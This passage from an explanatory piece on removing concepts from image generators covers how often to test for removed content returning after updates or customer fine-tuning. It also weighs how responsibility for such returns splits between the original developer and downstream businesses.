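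A smaller plan would generate 300 pictures for every concept each month and the full 3,000 for a different quarter of the concepts each month. This cuts the twelfth test to about 17,000 pictures. If a concept appears in 1% of pictures, a set of 300 still has a 95% chance of including it at least once. The plan could miss a concept that appears less often and returns for only a month or two, as many did in the SISS run.

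This schedule covers only the company's own updates. If customers can fine-tune the model, the company also needs to run the single-update test described earlier, perhaps every few months, by training copies of the model on the kinds of data customers are likely to use.

### Who is responsible for an accidental return

A small business might download the generator, fine-tune it on its own product photographs and publish the result, which now draws one of the removed actors. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that even well-meaning engineers may expose users to removed content in this way, and that developers can't currently guarantee that this won't happen.

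The argument for holding the original developer responsible is that it knew more than the business. It had the list of removed concepts, the tests and the original model, while the business may not have known that anyone had removed the actor. If the developer advertised the removal as permanent, the business had good reason to rely on that claim. If the developer never said that it didn't guarantee the removal, the lack of a guarantee is a poor excuse, particularly if an ordinary update test would have revealed the problem.

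However, the business chose the data and settings, and it was the last party able to check the model before the public used it. The developer can't see what people do with downloaded weights or test every possible update. Holding it responsible for every update would discourage anyone from publishing a model and give users little reason to test their own updates.

It would be reasonable to hold the developer and the business each responsible for what they could have checked. The developer should answer for content that returns after a kind of update it said the removal would survive, and for not saying which kinds it had tested. The business should answer for skipping a test the developer had given it, and for leaving the model online after learning that the content had returned. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can check every result, so it should keep most of the responsibility.

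This depends on users knowing what to test, but the list of removed content may itself be sensitive. Publishing the names of private people who asked for removal would expose them, and a detailed list of removed hazardous knowledge could guide someone looking for it. The developer could instead run a confidential service that checks a user's fine-tuned model and tells the user only whether it passed. However, some users would refuse to hand over a model trained on their own private data.
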